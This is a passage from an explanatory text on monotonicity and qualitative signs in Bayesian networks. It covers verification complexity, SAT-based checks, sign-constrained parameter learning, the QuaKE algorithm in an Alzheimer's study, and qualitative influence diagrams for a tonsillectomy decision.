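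They distinguish this from a rule that the most likely output must never fall. Suppose the probabilities of mild, moderate and severe disease are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 for one patient, and 0, 0.55 and 0.45 for another with worse symptoms. The second distribution dominates the first, but the most likely diagnosis falls from severe to moderate.

Checking either property is coNP^PP-complete. The "co" means that a "no" is easier to prove than a "yes". A single pair of patients, one with worse symptoms but a lower risk, is enough to prove that a network is not monotonic. Confirming such a pair takes a probability calculation, but proving that none exists may mean checking every possible pair. With 21 true-or-false tests, there are more than two million possible sets of results. In a singly connected network each calculation is quick, but the search can still be long, and the problem is coNP-complete.

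Passing signs is fast because checking whether the signs on the arrows guarantee monotonicity is easier than checking monotonicity itself. The builder reads these signs from the tables, and the program combines them. If the result is a question mark, the network may still be monotonic. In the earlier example of training and fitness, the arrow from training has a question mark, but if nobody can observe fitness, training always makes a person less likely to feel well.

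Van der Gaag and colleagues state that the sign check is sometimes inconclusive but never wrong. The sign rules support this for a single observation in a network of two-valued variables. For several observations, they argue that one can check each separately, but Harry's network is a counterexample. Sneezing has a positive influence on belief in a cold, and paw marks by themselves have none, so checking them separately would imply that neither observation can ever make a cold less likely. Yet if Harry is sneezing, the probability of a cold is 0.67 without paw marks and 0.27 with them.

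A program can avoid this mistake by treating all the other tests as observed when it works out each test's sign, so that the sign includes the effect of explaining away. The problem that Carter found recurs when variables have more than two values, since test results are usually effects of the disease.

Van der Gaag and colleagues tried the check on a two-valued version of the network for cancer of the oesophagus. The original network had classified about 85 percent of 156 patients correctly. Medical knowledge required monotonicity for 21 of its 23 tests, and the check confirmed it for 19. The other two violated it, which explained why the network had got the stage of the cancer wrong for a particular group of patients. The 19 confirmations are reliable only for each test taken alone.

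### Searching for counterexamples with logic

A builder who cares only about a yes-or-no decision can check the network exactly. Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, convert the network into a decision diagram, which leads from the observed values to "yes" if the outcome's probability passes a cut-off, typically 0.5, and otherwise to "no". They write the diagram as a logical formula, add a description of the behaviour they want to rule out, and give the result to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Any values it finds give the builder a counterexample, and if it proves that there are none, the network never behaves that way.

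To test monotonicity, the program makes three copies of the model with increasing values of one feature, such as a loan applicant's assets. The solver then searches for a case in which the yes-or-no decision changes and then changes back as that value increases.

The conversion took between two seconds and nearly five minutes on five published networks of 3 to 76 variables. It is needed only once per network, and each later check took less than seven seconds on average.

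Stepka and colleagues also trained ten networks on data from 10,000 credit records and tested them against 11 rules about who should count as creditworthy. One network obeyed seven rules, the most of any, and five obeyed none. All ten were between 68 and 72 percent accurate, so accuracy would not have revealed which networks broke the rules. For an applicant with high net worth and no debt, three networks failed the monotonicity test on assets, including the one that had obeyed the most rules.

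This test differs from a sign in several ways. It would miss a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6, because the decision stays the same. It allows one change of decision in either direction, so a network that approved poor applicants and refused rich ones would pass. A two-valued feature can't fail, because the test needs three different values. The published procedure also does not keep features outside the chosen profile the same across the three copies, so an apparent violation could come from a difference in income instead of assets.

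### Learning from small samples

Signs can also correct probabilities that a program learns from data. In the coma example, Feelders and van der Gaag start with 50 patients:

| | Raised calcium | Normal calcium |
|---|---|---|
| **Tumour** | 1 of 2 in a coma (0.50) | 1 of 2 (0.50) |
| **No tumour** | 13 of 14 (0.93) | 1 of 32 (0.03) |

Among patients with raised calcium, a tumour seems to reduce the risk of a coma from 93 to 50 percent. This is medically implausible, and the lower figure comes from only two patients. The program repairs the table by merging the two entries that violate the plus sign. Since 14 of the 16 patients with raised calcium are in a coma, both entries become 0.875.

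This is an example of isotonic regression, which finds the numbers closest to the original estimates that obey the signs, giving more weight to estimates based on more patients. When the effect has two values, these numbers are also the probabilities that make the data most likely while obeying the signs. In the repaired table, a tumour makes no difference for patients with raised calcium, which a plus sign allows. An expert who wants a difference has to specify its minimum size. Requiring a gap of at least 0.1 gives probabilities of 0.914 with a tumour and 0.814 without.

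To measure the benefit, Feelders and van der Gaag drew 100 samples of each size from a version of the network with known probabilities. The errors below are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are zero when the learned distribution matches the true one.

| Patients in sample | Error without signs | Error with signs | Samples counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 61 |
| 150 | 0.048 | 0.044 | 97 |
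| 500 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.0043 | 0.0041 | 100 |

Using the signs reduced the average error by roughly 5 to 8 percent. The averages exclude samples in which either method gave a possible event zero probability, which makes the error infinite. In a second version of the network, with more extreme probabilities, only two of the 100 samples of 50 patients each remained, so the result for that sample size is almost worthless.

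There is also evidence from real data. In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) used five public data sets on car fuel consumption, diabetes, breast tumours, survival after breast cancer surgery, and whether buyers would find a car acceptable. They chose arrows and signs from general knowledge without looking at the data, then trained on 1 to 50 cases and repeated each test 50 times.

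At nearly every sample size, the networks with signs classified new cases at least about as well as the same networks without them. With very few training cases, the two often tied. In the fuel data, signs made little difference when the program divided each measurement into two ranges, but they helped with finer divisions once there were more training cases. Altendorf and colleagues dropped five of their original ten data sets because some variables had 8 to 11 parents, which made the calculation too difficult. The experiment therefore leaves out the very large tables, where data are scarcest and help from signs would be most needed.

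### When the signs are wrong

For the breast cancer surgery data, Altendorf and colleagues had assumed that older patients were less likely to survive, but the records showed high survival among both the young and the old. Always guessing the most common outcome worked better here than the network with signs.

Wrong signs don't always do visible harm, however. *A new Parameter Learning Method for Bayesian Networks with Qualitative Influences* (Feelders, 2012) extends the merging method to variables with several ordered values by applying it at each threshold. One simulation used positive signs for two influences that were actually negative. With small samples, the resulting estimates were still closer to the truth than the raw frequencies were. Merging entries pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which reduces random error whether or not the signs are correct.

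An improvement over raw frequencies is therefore weak evidence that the signs themselves helped, and the coma experiment used this comparison. Altendorf and colleagues' comparison is fairer because their networks without signs already included a Laplace correction, which smooths the estimates by adding imaginary cases to every entry.

Another problem with treating signs as fixed rules is that no amount of data can overturn a wrong one. A builder can instead apply the signs to a prior estimate, which the data then adjust. Suppose the prior for each entry counts as much as two patients. The estimated risk of a coma with raised calcium is then (1 + 2t)/4 with a tumour and (13 + 2u)/16 without one, where t and u are the prior estimates and the sign requires u ≤ t. The first is at most 0.75 and the second at least 0.81, so the result breaks the sign whatever the values of t and u, even though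 the data include only two patients with both raised calcium and a tumour. To prevent this, the builder has to give the prior more weight, which means judging how many patients the doctors' knowledge should count as.

### Extracting signs from a learned network

One can also read signs from a network that a program has learned. For every threshold of the effect, QuaKE, an algorithm from 2021, compares the probabilities under every pair of values of the cause. If all the comparisons point the same way, it reports a sign. It measures the strength of the influence by adding up the differences and dividing by the number of values of the cause. In Carter's table, X would have a positive influence on Y with a strength of 0.32, but the influence of Y on X would get no sign because one comparison fails. QuaKE thus avoids the error of assuming that an influence has the same sign in both directions.

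Singh, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, applied QuaKE to 162 recordings of verbal fluency tests taken by healthy people and people with mild cognitive impairment. In each test, the person had one minute to name as many animals, vegetables or words starting with a given letter as they could. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, a medical language model picked out the answers, and ordinary programs calculated eight measures, such as the number of words and their average length.

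Experts had listed seven signs in advance, such as a negative sign from impairment to the number of animals or vegetables named. QuaKE found all seven, plus nine others. The experts agreed with eight of the nine but were less sure about the ninth, that impairment leads people to give longer words in the letter task.

The nine additional signs are weaker evidence than the match with the experts' seven signs. Singh and colleagues reduced every measure to two values, above or below its mean, and made no allowance for chance differences, so QuaKE was almost certain to return a plus or a minus for all 16 combinations of measure and task. All 16 signs are averages over the other variables, so they may not hold in every context.

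Singh and colleagues also had a language model draw the graph. They asked it for a graph several times and combined the answers, adding the most frequent arrows first and skipping any that would create a cycle. The result included 12 of the 15 arrows in an expert's graph, but 43 percent of its arrows were not in the expert's graph. A standard algorithm that infers arrows from data found only one of the 15. These figures measure only the choice of arrows, because the signs came from the recordings.

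### Choosing an action

A network can support decisions if it also includes the available actions and the utility of each outcome, which is a number for how desirable it is. A plus from an action to utility then means that taking the action is at least as good as not taking it. Renooij and van der Gaag (1998), in *Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to remove a child's tonsils, with these utilities:

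| | Operate | Don't operate |
|---|---|---|
| **Tonsillitis** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **No tonsillitis** | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The arrow from the operation to utility has a question mark because operating is better only if the child has tonsillitis. But the operation and tonsillitis have a positive additive synergy, since 0.5 + 1.0 is greater than 0.2 + 0.5. The case for operating therefore gets stronger as tonsillitis becomes more likely. If the doctor confirms tonsillitis, the signs are enough to recommend the operation, provided the question mark means that the effect changes direction, not that its direction is unknown.

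The published procedure goes further and recommends operating whenever the evidence makes tonsillitis more likely, which can be a mistake. With the probabilities in the example, a severe sore throat raises the chance of tonsillitis from 0.10 to 0.51. Operating has a utility of 0.5, but not operating has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 1.0 = 0.59. Operating is better only if the probability of tonsillitis is above 0.625, and the doctor needs numbers to find that threshold. The synergy guarantees only that if operating is already the better choice, it remains so after further evidence of tonsillitis.
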